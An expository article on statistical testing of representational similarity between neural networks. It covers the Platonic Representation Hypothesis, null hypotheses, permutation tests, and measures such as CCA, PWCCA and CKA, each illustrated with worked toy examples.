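# Testing whether neural networks represent the same things in related ways: the null hypothesis, the similarity measures and the evidence across models and modalities

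## What is compared, and the claim under test

An artificial neural network turns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into long lists of numbers, called representations, before producing its output. Two networks' representations may be related even if the networks differ in design, training data and type of input. For example, one network might represent different photographs of dogs similarly, while another represents different sentences about dogs similarly. Since the mid-2010s, machine learning researchers have tried to measure whether representations are related across networks, borrowing many of their methods from neuroscience and statistics.

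If text and images lead networks to the same internal organisation, it may hardly matter which of them a developer trains on. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) notes that proponents of language-only training have read this idea as support for their approach. But lists of numbers can also look alike by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that several popular similarity scores are well above zero for pure noise, so a high score needs a statistical test to support it.

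### Layers, units and the representation matrix

A network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers from the previous layer, combines them using weights learned in training, and outputs a new list. Each position in the list is a unit, the number at that position is the unit's activation, and the layer's width, d, is its number of units. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, write a network with L layers as a chain of functions, f = f⁽ᴸ⁾ ∘ … ∘ f⁽¹⁾. The representation of an input at layer l is the output of the first l functions.

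Suppose someone has five photographs, each with a caption: a beagle on a lawn, a poodle on a kitchen chair, a sailing boat, an orange ferry, and a bowl of oranges on a kitchen table. The photographs go through an image network and the captions through a text network. At one chosen layer the image network has three units and the text network has two. (Both networks are imaginary, and far too small to be of any use.)

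| Input | Image network (X): units 1, 2, 3 | Text network (Y): units 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Beagle | 5, 1, 0 | 0, 6 |
| Poodle | 4, 1, 1 | 1, 4 |
| Sailing boat | 0, 5, 1 | 7, 1 |
| Ferry | 1, 4, 3 | 6, 0 |
| Oranges | 1, 0, 5 | 2, 1 |

Each block of numbers is a representation matrix, with one row per input and one column per unit. Both matrices have n = 5 rows, but X has 3 columns and Y has 2. The inputs are paired, so row 4 of X comes from the photograph of the ferry and row 4 of Y comes from its caption. This pairing is the only link between the two matrices, and all the tests in this field depend on it.

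Real matrices are much larger. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026), Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues compare 1,024 image–caption pairs at a time, using language models whose representations have 1,536 to 5,120 numbers. A language model produces one list of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word), so they average over the tokens to get a single row per caption. For images, they use the list at the class token, a special summary position.

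The matrices above are representations in the engineer's sense: internal encodings that a model can use. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) contrasts this with the philosopher's sense, in which a state has to be *about* something and can misrepresent it.

### Why correlating the columns fails

We can't compare X and Y by correlating column 1 with column 1, column 2 with column 2, and so on, because X has a third column and Y does not. Even if the widths were equal, the units have no natural order, so we wouldn't know which columns to pair. Column 1 of X has a correlation of −0.86 with column 1 of Y and +0.95 with column 2, and nothing makes either the right comparison. As Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) point out in *Convergent Learning*, shuffling the units of a layer and shuffling the outgoing weights to match produces an equivalent network.

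One way to compare two networks is to search the second for the best match to each unit in the first. Li and colleagues did this for networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and found good matches for some units but not others. Groups of units in different networks spanned similar spaces, but the individual axes within those spaces differed.

We can plot the five captions as points, with unit 1 on the horizontal axis and unit 2 on the vertical axis. If we rotate the axes by about 48 degrees without moving the points, every caption gets new coordinates, and the correlation between image unit 1 and the first text coordinate goes from −0.86 to zero. The distance between the beagle and poodle captions stays the same, as does the distance between every other pair. The network's output need not change either, because the next layer can apply the opposite rotation to its weights.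 Since the correlation between individual units depends on the choice of axes, it is a poor guide to whether two networks are related.

This argument has limits. Klabunde and colleagues mention word representations in which each axis has a fixed meaning, such as a scale from "dark" to "bright", and rotating these loses that meaning. The argument also doesn't extend to every transformation of a space. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues argue in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) that a similarity score should ignore rotations and overall changes of scale, but not stretching along only some directions. Such stretching changes which inputs are close to each other and affects how training proceeds.

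### Comparing how inputs relate to each other

The way out is to stop comparing units and compare relations between inputs. For each network separately, measure how far apart every two inputs are. Five inputs give ten pairs, whatever the width of the layer:

| Pair | Distance in X (images) | Distance in Y (text) |
|---|---|---|
| Beagle – poodle | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Beagle – sailing boat | 6.5 | 8.6 |
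| Beagle – ferry | 5.8 | 8.5 |
| Beagle – oranges | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Poodle – sailing boat | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| Poodle – ferry | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| Poodle – oranges | 5.1 | 3.2 |
| Sailing boat – ferry | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Sailing boat – oranges | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| Ferry – oranges | 4.5 | 4.1 |

The two columns are comparable because each row concerns the same two things in both networks. The dogs are close together in both, and so are the boats. The networks differ on the oranges, whose nearest neighbour among the photographs is the ferry, which has the same colour, and among the captions is the poodle, which is also in a kitchen.

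Kornblith and colleagues present this step as their key insight for neural networks, and they credit neuroscience with the tables. Neuroscientists had faced the same obstacle with brains. *Representational geometry*, a review from that field, explains that comparing activity patterns directly would require a map from, say, single neurons to the units of a computer model, which is hard to establish and usually takes a separate experiment. Comparing tables of distances makes the map unnecessary, but it cannot show which unit does what.

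The last step is to reduce the two tables to one score. Many formulas do this, and they give high scores to different kinds of similarity. Some use all the distances, and others use only which inputs are nearest neighbours.

### The claims that need a test

Li and colleagues named the older claim "convergent learning". It concerns networks of one design, trained on the same set of images from different random starting points. Such networks often perform about equally well, but they may have learned either the same features or different ones that work about as well. Li and colleagues used "convergence" to mean either that individual units match across networks or that groups of units cover similar spaces.

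*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) made the much bolder claim that networks with different training goals, data and modalities (types of input) are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of real objects. In the analogy, photographs and captions are the shadows, and the world that produced them is the object. The idea is that a network that gets good enough at modelling either photographs or captions ends up modelling the world.

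Huh and colleagues suggest three pressures in this direction. Training on more tasks leaves fewer representations that work for all of them. The set of solutions a larger network can reach is more likely to include the best one. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, and this tendency is stronger in larger networks.

They also give a small mathematical argument, for an idealised world made of discrete events. Consider a network that learns to tell observations that occur close together in time from observations drawn at random. At its optimum, the similarity it assigns to observations a and b equals, up to a constant,

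log [ P(a | b) / P(a) ],

where P(a | b) is the probability of observing a near b. This quantity, the pointwise mutual information, measures how much more often a turns up near b than it does in general. Now suppose every event yields exactly one photograph and one caption, and each of these identifies the event. The probabilities are then the same for photographs as for captions, so both networks arrive at the same table of similarities.

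The one-to-one assumption is the weak point, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge. A caption leaves out most of what is in a photograph, and they ask how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They fall back on a weaker claim, that two networks will agree only up to a limit set by the information their inputs share and the capacity of each model.

Researchers have since proposed weaker forms of the hypothesis. In the "Aristotelian" version from Gröger and colleagues, networks converge only on which items are near each other, not on the distances between them. Convergence of the whole geometry would imply convergence of these neighbourhoods, but the reverse does not hold. Landau and Keren separate the claim that models come to share a statistical structure from the claim that this structure is the structure of reality. Similarity scores are relevant to the first claim but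 do not settle the second.

### The vocabulary of testing

The *null hypothesis* is the possibility that a test is meant to rule out. For the five photographs, it is that the pairing makes no difference, as if the captions had been assigned to the photographs at random.

A *test statistic* is a single number that should be large if the null hypothesis is false. A simple one counts the inputs that have the same nearest neighbour in both networks. This is true of the beagle, the poodle, the sailing boat and the ferry but not of the oranges, so the count is 4 out of 5.

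Five captions can be assigned to five photographs in 120 ways. The count averages 1.25 across all of them, and it is 4 or more in ten, including the true pairing, where it is 4. The *p-value* is the probability of a test statistic at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis, and everything else the test assumes, were true. Here it is 10/120, or about 0.083. Two of the ten pairings have a higher count than the true one, the maximum of 5, and both give the boats' captions to the dogs and the dogs' captions to the boats.

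By convention, a researcher rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is at or below a cut-off fixed in advance, usually 0.05, so this result would not count as significant. That does not mean that the networks are unrelated, or that the null hypothesis has an 8.3% chance of being true. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) list both among the common misreadings in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. They also warn that a researcher cannot tell from a small p-value alone which assumption failed. The null hypothesis may be false, or somebody may have tried many layers and reported the best.

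A *false positive* is a rejection of the null hypothesis when it is true. With a valid test and a cut-off of 0.05, someone who tested a hundred pairs of unrelated networks should expect no more than about five false positives. *Power* is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when there is a real relation of a given strength. The test on five photographs has very little power, because only a perfect count of 5 gives a p-value below the cut-off (p = 2/120, or about 0.017). A strong but imperfect relation will therefore usually go undetected. Using more photographs would increase the power.

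An *effect size* measures how strong a relation is, not how sure we can be that it exists. Agreement on 4 of 5 nearest neighbours, compared with 1.25 for random pairings, is a large effect but weak evidence. With thousands of photographs, it is common to find a trivial effect with a very small p-value.

### Any relation, how strong, and whether it grows

Much of the confusion about the Platonic Representation Hypothesis comes from treating three questions as one: whether two networks' representations are related at all, how strongly they are related, and whether the relation gets stronger as models improve.

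A significance test addresses only whether two given networks are related at all on a given set of inputs. With enough photographs, a suitable test would detect a relation between the image network above and a text network that only separated animals from everything else, but few people would say that those two networks shared a model of reality.

The strength of the similarity is harder to judge, because the scores have no natural scale. Huh and colleagues reported a score of 0.16, where 1 is the theoretical maximum, and left open whether the gap was noise or a major difference still to be explained. Herbst and colleagues raise a similar question about a score of 0.3, so they compare cross-modal scores with those of untrained networks, networks trained jointly on images and text, and pairs that share a modality. Comparison with chance can't replace these comparisons, because a score far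 above chance can still be low. Koepke and colleagues describe a case in which the overlap between neighbours is about 800 times the chance level but still only about 1%. They argue that identical representations would agree on neighbours at every level of detail, so this is partial, coarse agreement rather than convergence.

The claim that networks are converging means that they are becoming more closely related, which a test on a single pair of networks can't establish. Even a strong relation may show no trend across generations, while a weak one may be growing steadily. Testing for a trend requires many models, ranked by ability, with a similarity score for each. Herbst and colleagues do this with 21 language models, comparing each model's alignment with an image network to its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A rising trend may still not reflect convergence, because more capable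 models tend to be wider and deeper, and Gröger and colleagues show that width and depth can raise raw similarity scores even between unrelated networks.

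## Stating the null hypothesis

For the five photographs, the null hypothesis was that it makes no difference which caption goes with which photograph. Most tests in this field use that meaning of "unrelated", but a researcher may instead want to rule out that the two networks are no more alike than two untrained ones, that they agree only on the difference between dogs and boats, or that more capable models agree no better than less capable ones. Each of these is a separate null hypothesis with its own *reference distribution*, the spread of scores to expect if that hypothesis is true.

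| Null hypothesis | Reference distribution | What a rejection shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence: the rows of X and Y are statistically independent | Scores after shuffling the pairing | The two representations have some information in common | How much, and whether it comes from training or was already in the inputs |
| Untrained networks: the trained networks are no more similar than untrained ones given the same inputs | Scores of many pairs of networks with random weights | The trained pair is more similar than random weights would make it | Whether the cause is similar data, similar training goals or the structure of the world |
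| Known factor: the networks are similar only because of a known factor, such as object category | Scores after shuffling within categories only | The networks also agree on differences inside categories | Which finer differences they agree on |
| No growth: similarity does not increase with capability | Trends after shuffling the capability values among the models | More capable models in this set have more similar representations | Whether capability is the cause, or something that goes with it, such as width |

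None of the four determines what a representation is about. Landau and Keren illustrate this with a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If dogs reliably cause an internal state, that state also varies with the light that dogs reflect, and a horse in poor light may cause it too. Correlation alone can't determine which of these the state represents.

### The four hypotheses in detail

Kalinina, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019), in *A Test for Shared Patterns in Cross-modal Brain Activation Analysis*, wrote down the independence null for a similar problem in neuroscience. Nine people in a brain scanner looked at pictures of people and cars, imagined them with their eyes closed, and prepared to search for them in a scene. The researchers wanted to know whether, say, looking and imagining produced related patterns of brain activity. They paired patterns for the same category from two of these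 tasks. If P is the joint distribution of a pair (x, y), their null hypothesis is

P = P_X × P_Y,

where P_X and P_Y are the distributions of x and y taken separately. In other words, knowing x is no help in predicting y.

In their simulated data, a category effect breaks this condition. Each pattern was the sum of a category effect, a modality effect and random noise. The modality effect was the same for every pattern from one modality, so it had no bearing on the pairing. The category effect was present in both members of a pair, which was enough to make the null hypothesis false.

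For Kalinina and colleagues, a common category effect was the discovery they were after. For someone who suspects that two networks have a detailed model of the world in common, it may be the dull explanation to rule out first. The known-factor null allows for it by requiring independence only within each category c:

P(x, y | c) = P(x | c) × P(y | c).

The five photographs show how much difference this can make. Two are of dogs, two are of boats, and the oranges are in a category of their own, so there are only 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 ways to reassign the captions within categories. The number of inputs with the same nearest neighbour in both networks is 4 in every case, which gives a p-value of 4/4, or 1. With all 120 reassignments, it was 0.083. The nearest-neighbour count had detected the division into categories and nothing finer. (Nor could it have given a significant result here, since the smallest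 possible p-value with four arrangements is 0.25.)

To test the untrained-network null, a researcher gives both networks fresh random weights, passes the same inputs through them, computes the score, and repeats this perhaps a few hundred times. Because the inputs stay paired, the reference distribution includes any similarity that the inputs produce between networks, whether or not they are trained. The result depends on how the researcher draws the random weights and on whether both networks are untrained or only one.

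The unit of analysis for the no-growth null is the model, not the input. If capability makes no difference, every assignment of the capability values to the models' similarity scores is equally probable, so shuffling those values produces the reference distribution. Adding inputs makes each score more precise but doesn't increase the number of models. Models from the same family also tend to have similar training data and designs, so twenty models may provide far fewer than twenty independent observations.

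### Zero correlation and independence

Researchers often describe unrelated representations as "uncorrelated", but zero correlation is a weaker condition than independence. Suppose one network has a single unit with activation x, and another has a single unit with activation y = x². If five inputs give x the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, then y takes the values 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4. The correlation between x and y is zero, even though x determines y.

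Correlation measures how well a straight line describes the relation between two quantities. Here y falls as x rises to 0, then rises symmetrically. Since x averages zero, the correlation is zero if the products of x and y sum to zero, which they do: −8 − 1 + 0 + 1 + 8 = 0. The same would be true for any x distributed symmetrically about 0. But x and y are far from independent. Only two of the five inputs give y = 4, yet knowing that x = 2 makes it certain that y = 4.

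Shuffling the pairing gives a reference distribution for independence for any test statistic, but the choice of statistic determines which kinds of dependence the test can detect. If the statistic is the absolute value of the correlation between x and y, the true pairing scores zero. No pairing can score lower, so all 120 score at least as high and the p-value is 1. If the statistic is the correlation between x² and y, the true pairing has the maximum score of 1. Only 4 of the 120 pairings, including the true one, reach that score, because two inputs have y = 4, two have y = 1, and swapping equal values changes nothing. The p-value is 4/120, or about 0.033. This second test is valid only if the researcher chose x² before looking at the data.

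Published similarity measures also differ in which relations they can detect. CKA (centered kernel alignment) measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well two tables of input-to-input similarities agree. Its linear version is zero exactly when every unit of one network is uncorrelated with every unit of the other, so it would miss the relation between x and x². Kalinina and colleagues used correlations between activity patterns. They note that this works best when the effect is close to linear, though their shuffling procedure remains valid with other similarity measures.

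So a rejection is evidence of dependence whichever measure the researcher used, but a failure to reject may only mean that the measure can't detect the kind of dependence that exists.

### When shuffling is valid

Shuffling works because, if the null hypothesis is true, there is nothing special about the true pairing. The formal condition is *exchangeability*. Let π be a permutation, meaning a reordering, of the n rows, and let π(Y) be the matrix Y with its rows in that order. Gröger and colleagues state the condition as

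P(X, Y) = P(X, π(Y)) for every permutation π,

where P is the joint distribution of the two whole matrices under the null hypothesis.

Independence implies this condition if the pairs are separate draws from one population. In that case the probability of the whole data set is a product with one factor per pair:

p(x₁, y₁) × p(x₂, y₂) × … × p(xₙ, yₙ).

If the rows are drawn independently from the same distribution, their joint probability is the product of the factors p(xᵢ, yᵢ). If x and y are also independent, each factor splits into p(xᵢ) × p(yᵢ). Re-pairing the rows then only reorders the terms, so the product stays the same. Kalinina and colleagues rely on this argument and caution that permutation tests, which make few assumptions about the data, still need the assumption that the rows are drawn this way.

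The argument fails if the rows depend on each other. Suppose row i of X comes from second i of a film, and row i of Y comes from second i of an unrelated sound recording. Both representations drift slowly, so moments close in time have small distances between them in both tables, which makes the tables similar. Shuffling the rows of Y destroys its drift and lowers the score, so the test produces a false positive.

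Near-copies cause a similar problem. If a data set contains ten almost identical photographs of one ferry with ten almost identical captions, those ten rows are neighbours in both networks, but they are closer to one piece of evidence than ten. For grouped data, Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles that preserve the dependence, either by moving whole blocks of rows or by shuffling only within blocks. Moving whole segments of the recording preserves most of its drift, whereas shuffling within categories tests the known-factor null.

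### Two networks with the same input

The independence null is problematic when both networks process the same photographs. If a is a photograph and f and g are the two trained networks, the rows of X are f(a), the rows of Y are g(a), and only a varies from row to row.

If f gives every photograph a different representation, we could in principle recover a from f(a) and then compute g(a) exactly. f(a) and g(a) can then be independent only if g gives every photograph the same representation. Networks that discard information could also be independent if, for example, one encoded only colour and the other only shape, and colour and shape were unrelated across the photographs. Trained networks are unlikely to divide up information so neatly, so we can be nearly certain that the null hypothesis is false before running the test. If the test rejects it, we mostly learn that we used enough photographs.

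Independent networks are easy to confuse with independent representations. Maria Brbić, Gröger's co-author, asks in EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* why a metric should report any similarity between two independent random models that "have never seen data". The representations of such models are independent if the models receive unrelated inputs, but usually not if they receive the same photographs, even though their weights are still independent.

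The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a standard theorem about random projections, gives one estimate of how similar the outputs of two random networks are when they have the same input. Multiplying the coordinates of n points, in a space with any number of dimensions, by a matrix of random numbers gives each point d new coordinates. If d is larger than a constant times log(n)/ε², then with high probability no distance between two points changes by more than a factor of 1 ± ε, apart from an overall change of scale. If the random numbers come from a normal distribution, the typical error in a squared distance is √(2/d), which is about 4% for d = 1,024.

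An untrained linear layer is a random matrix of this kind. Two wide layers with independent weights should both keep the distances between photographs almost unchanged, so the distances in one layer should be similar to those in the other. If so, a permutation test will detect a relation between two untrained networks.

An appendix simulation by Gröger and colleagues appears to contradict this. They generated random Gaussian inputs, passed the same inputs through two independent random maps, and compared the outputs with CKA. The maps were either linear or random multilayer networks, and raw CKA rose with width for both. But the calibrated score, rescaled so that the permutation test's threshold is 0 and perfect similarity is 1, stayed at zero. They conclude that shared inputs inflate scores without producing genuine convergence, and that calibration removes the inflation however the representations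 arise.

Both results can be correct, because keeping distances to within 4% is of little use if the distances themselves differ by less than 4%. Suppose the inputs have m independent Gaussian coordinates. The squared distance between two inputs then typically differs from the average by a fraction √(2/m). For m = 10 this is about 45%, and both networks preserve which inputs are near each other and which are far apart. For m = 100,000 it is about 0.45%. The inputs are then almost equally far apart, which EPFL describes as distances "concentrating", and the two networks' random errors are much larger than the differences between distances.

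For linear maps with Gaussian weights, the correlation between the squared distances in the two networks works out at about

d / (d + m).

If d is much larger than m, the networks agree almost perfectly. If m is much larger than d, they hardly agree at all. The same calculation gives approximate values of linear CKA for 1,024 inputs and two layers of 1,024 units:

| Input dimensions, m | CKA, true pairing | Average CKA, shuffled pairing | Excess over shuffled, as a share of the maximum possible |
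|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| 100,000 | 0.503 | 0.497 | 0.01 |

The last column is close to a calibrated score, which uses the test's threshold instead of the average. The column's value in the bottom row would look like zero on a graph, but a permutation test with 1,024 inputs could still detect the difference.

Gröger and colleagues give neither the dimension of the shared input nor the number of inputs for this simulation. The sample sizes of 128 and 256 on their project page belong to demonstrations with independent data. For the linear maps, we should expect a calibrated score near zero if the input had far more dimensions than the layers had units, or if there were very few inputs. But if the shared input is a single number, every linear map places the inputs along a straight line with the same relative spacing, so two such maps agree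 perfectly. The claim that calibration removes the effect regardless of how the representations arise is therefore too strong.

Photographs are probably closer to the top of the table than their size suggests. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, but neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, and a few broad patterns such as overall brightness account for much of the variation. The formula depends on the effective number of dimensions, which is small if most of the variation lies along a few directions. Nonlinear networks need a different formula, but in many standard designs the similarity between two inputs' representations also depends less on the particular random weights as the layers get wider.

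When two networks process the same photographs, a permutation test can reject independence even if neither has been trained. A null distribution built from untrained networks is more informative here, because it already includes whatever similarity comes from the photographs.

### Photographs and captions

A photograph and its caption are different inputs, so recovering the photograph is not enough to compute the caption's representation. If a is the photograph and b is its caption, the corresponding rows of the two matrices are f(a) and g(b). These rows can be dependent only if a and b are related and both networks preserve some of what relates them.

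A caption usually describes something in its photograph, so the two are related, but the relation is hard to find in the raw inputs. A photograph of a beagle on a lawn may be closer in pixel values to one of an empty football pitch than to one of a poodle in a kitchen. An untrained language model represents each word with random numbers, so "beagle" is no more likely to be near "poodle" than near "ferry". For both networks to place the two dogs close together, the image network must give less weight to the lawn, and the language model must have learned from other text that both words refer to dogs.

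Distance preservation doesn't by itself make image and language models agree. An untrained image network may keep the distances between photographs, and an untrained language model may keep some of the distances between their captions, but the two models will agree only as far as those original distances do. The original distances may agree somewhat, since crowded scenes may have longer captions, for example, and dark photographs may have captions containing the word "night". Untrained networks are therefore still worth including as a comparison.

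Rejecting independence is more informative here than for two networks with the same input, but independence is still easy to reject. Gröger and colleagues obtained p-values below 0.05 for all 204 pairs of image and language models they tested, from the weakest to the strongest, even though most of the increase in linear CKA with capability disappeared after calibration. Because the test rejected independence for every pair, its rejections can't be used to identify which pairs are closely related.

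## Measures that compare overall geometry

Shuffling the pairing works with any similarity score, so a test for independence still requires choosing one. The measures in this section use either all the distances between inputs or all the correlations between units, unlike the nearest-neighbour count.

Another pair of imaginary networks, with two units each, is small enough to compare by hand. Every column averages zero, so centering is unnecessary.

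| Input | Image network (X): units 1, 2 | Text network (Y): units 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Beagle | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Poodle | 2, 1 | 2, −1 |
| Sailing boat | −2, 1 | −2, −1 |
| Ferry | −3, −2 | −2, 0 |

In both networks unit 1 separates the dogs from the boats. They have little in common on unit 2.

### Which differences a measure ignores

A measure is *invariant* to a transformation if applying it to either matrix leaves the score unchanged. Klabunde and colleagues list six kinds of transformation that matter for neural networks. *Permutations* reorder the units. *Orthogonal transformations* include permutations, rotations and reflections. *Invertible linear transformations* include all orthogonal transformations, plus stretching along some directions and any other re-mixing of the units that can be undone. *Isotropic scaling* multiplies every number by the same positive constant, *translation*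 adds the same list of numbers to every row, and *affine transformations* combine translation with an invertible linear transformation.

A measure can't distinguish two representations that differ only by a transformation it ignores, so more invariance can make a measure less useful. Mutual information, a general measure of dependence, ignores every invertible transformation, including nonlinear ones. Kornblith and colleagues point out that in a network that discards nothing, the mutual information between any two layers equals the entropy of the input, whatever the network has learned. They conclude that mutual information isn't useful for comparing representations.

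### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of X's units and a weighted sum of Y's units that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds a second pair of weighted sums, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until the narrower layer has no directions left. The i-th canonical correlation is

ρᵢ = max corr(Xwᵢ, Yvᵢ),

where wᵢ and vᵢ are the two lists of weights, and each new weighted sum must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones from the same network.

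Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, set out the computation:

1. Subtract each column's mean.
2. "Whiten" each matrix, which means re-mixing its units until they are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
3. Compute the table of correlations between the whitened units of X and those of Y.
4. Take the singular value decomposition of that table, which splits it into a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and another rotation. The stretch factors, called singular values, are the canonical correlations.

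The usual score is the mean of the ρᵢ or of their squares. Whitening removes the effect of any invertible re-mixing, and centring removes translations, so CCA is invariant to all invertible affine transformations. Morcos and colleagues considered this an advantage because a layer's output typically goes through an affine transformation before the network uses it again. But CCA also gives a direction with hardly any variation the same weight as the one that separates dogs from boats. Two networks that match only in the directions that vary most can therefore get the same score as two that match only in the directions that vary least. CCA also misses nonlinear relations, such as y = x² in the earlier example, because it correlates only weighted sums.

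For the four inputs above, doubling image unit 1 and subtracting image unit 2 gives 6, 3, −5 and −4. Doubling text unit 1 and adding text unit 2 gives the same numbers, so the first canonical correlation is 1. The second is 0.65, and the mean of the two is 0.83.

### When a layer is as wide as the data set

That perfect correlation tells us nothing about the two networks. We would get one from almost any numbers in a table of this size.

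A unit's activations for n inputs are a list of n numbers, or a point in n-dimensional space. Centring removes one dimension, so four inputs give a three-dimensional space. The weighted sums of two units fill a plane in this space, and two planes through the origin of a three-dimensional space always share at least a line. Any point on that line is a weighted sum of the first network's units and also of the second's, so the two sums have a correlation of 1. In general, if the units within each layer are linearly independent, at least d_X + d_Y − (n − 1) of the canonical correlations equal 1, where d_X and d_Y are the widths of the two layers.

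If either layer has n − 1 linearly independent units, weighted sums of those units can reproduce any centred list of n numbers, including the centred activations of every unit in the other network. Every canonical correlation is then 1, even if both matrices contain only independent random noise.

Kornblith and colleagues prove that the problem extends to every measure with the same invariance. Suppose X and Z are two n × d matrices of rank n, the highest rank that n rows allow. If d is larger than n, add rows to each until both are square and invertible, and call the results X′ and Z′. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Z′ is invertible and turns X into Z, since XA = Z. A measure that ignores invertible linear transformations must therefore give X and Z the same score against any third representation. (Their threshold is n rather than n − 1 because the theorem doesn't assume centred columns.)

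A permutation test can't correct the score. Shuffling the rows of Y doesn't change how many dimensions its columns span, so every shuffled pairing also has canonical correlations of 1. The p-value is then 1 however closely the networks are related. Typical comparisons are well past the point where this happens. Herbst and colleagues, for example, used 1,024 image–caption pairs, fewer than the 1,536 units in their narrowest language model.

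### SVCCA and PWCCA

Two variants of CCA try to give less weight to unimportant directions. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) removes low-variance directions before applying CCA. It uses a singular value decomposition to order each layer's directions by variance, keeps enough to account for 99% of the total, and reports the mean canonical correlation of those that remain. Raghu and colleagues found that low-variance directions were mostly noise. In one layer of 512 units, keeping only the 25 most useful directions that SVCCA identified gave nearly the same classification accuracy as keeping all 512.

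SVCCA is still invariant to rotation and isotropic scaling, but it is invariant to stretching only if SVCCA keeps the same directions afterwards. In the toy pair, it keeps every direction, so it gives the same score as plain CCA, 0.83. If we shrink image unit 2 to a tenth of its size, one direction of X falls to about 0.2% of the variance. SVCCA then discards that direction, and the score rises to 0.98. SVCCA avoids the width problem only if 99% of the variance fits into far fewer directions than there are inputs.

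Morcos and colleagues keep all the directions but weight them. In projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), the score is

PWCCA = Σ αᵢρᵢ / Σ αᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|.

Here hᵢ is the i-th weighted sum Xwᵢ, rescaled to length 1, and xⱼ is the j-th column of X. ⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩ is the sum, over the inputs, of the products of their matching entries. A direction gets a large weight if it accounts for much of X's activity. In synthetic data with a known mixture of common structure and noise, the plain mean underestimated the common structure as the noise grew, while the weighted mean stayed largely stable.

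The difference also mattered for real networks. Morcos and colleagues trained one group of five networks on correctly labelled images and another on randomly labelled ones, which a network can only memorise. Measured with PWCCA, the networks trained on correct labels were more similar to each other in their later layers than the memorising networks were. The unweighted mean gave the same broad pattern but did not show the increase in similarity over the final two layers.

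PWCCA is an awkward measure of geometry. Its weights come from X alone, so exchanging X and Y can change the score. Rotating X can also change it, because the formula sums absolute values over individual units. Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring both the correlations and the products removes the dependence on X's axes and gives the share of X's variance that a linear regression on Y explains.

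### HSIC and centered kernel alignment

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) starts from similarities between inputs. A *kernel* is a function that assigns a similarity to any two representations from the same network. Applying one kernel to every pair of rows in X gives an n × n table K, and applying another to the rows of Y gives a table L. The next step is to centre both tables by subtracting the mean of its row and of its column from every entry and adding back the overall mean. Multiplying the centred tables entry by entry and adding up the products gives

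HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²,

where H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ is the matrix that does the centring, and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries.

HSIC grows when someone multiplies all the activations by a constant. CKA removes this dependence:

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √[HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L)].

The simplest kernel is the linear one, the sum of the products of two rows' activations. For matrices with centred columns the formula then reduces to

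linear CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The entries of YᵀX are the covariances between the units of Y and those of X, apart from a factor of n − 1 that cancels.

For the toy pair, the first entry of YᵀX is the product of text unit 1 and image unit 1, summed over the four inputs, which is 2×3 + 2×2 + (−2)×(−2) + (−2)×(−3) = 20. The other three entries are 4, 6 and −2, and the squares of all four sum to 456. The entries of XᵀX are 26, 6, 6 and 6, so its norm is 28. The entries of YᵀY are 16, 4, 4 and 6, so its norm is 18. Linear CKA is therefore 456 / (28 × 18), or 0.90.

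Statisticians had known this formula since 1976 as the RV coefficient of Robert and Escoufier:

RV = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) / √[tr(XXᵀXXᵀ) × tr(YYᵀYYᵀ)].

The two are identical on centred data, because tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = ‖YᵀX‖² and the same identity applies to both terms in the denominator. This identity is also why input-to-input similarities can be compared using correlations between units.

Linear CKA is invariant to orthogonal transformations, isotropic scaling and, thanks to centring, translations. It is not invariant to stretching. Kornblith and colleagues explain the difference from CCA by breaking X and Y into their *principal components*, perpendicular directions ordered by how much variance they account for. If uᵢ and vⱼ are the components of X and Y, viewed as lists of n numbers of length 1, the mean squared canonical correlation is proportional to

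Σᵢⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩²,

and linear CKA is proportional to

Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩²,

where λᵢ and μⱼ are the variances of the two components. CCA counts all components equally, and CKA weights each pair by the product of their variances.

Kornblith and colleagues also proposed a sanity check. They trained ten image networks with the same ten-layer design from different random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they tested whether the most similar layer of another network was the corresponding one. With the output layer excluded, a random guess would be right about one time in nine.

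| Measure | Corresponding layer found |
|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

These results helped make CKA the standard choice, but the gap between measures depends on the type of network. In transformers, the design behind current language models, all the measures found the corresponding layer much more often than chance. PWCCA was right 87% to 96% of the time and linear CKA 74% to 96%, depending on which part of the layer the representation came from.

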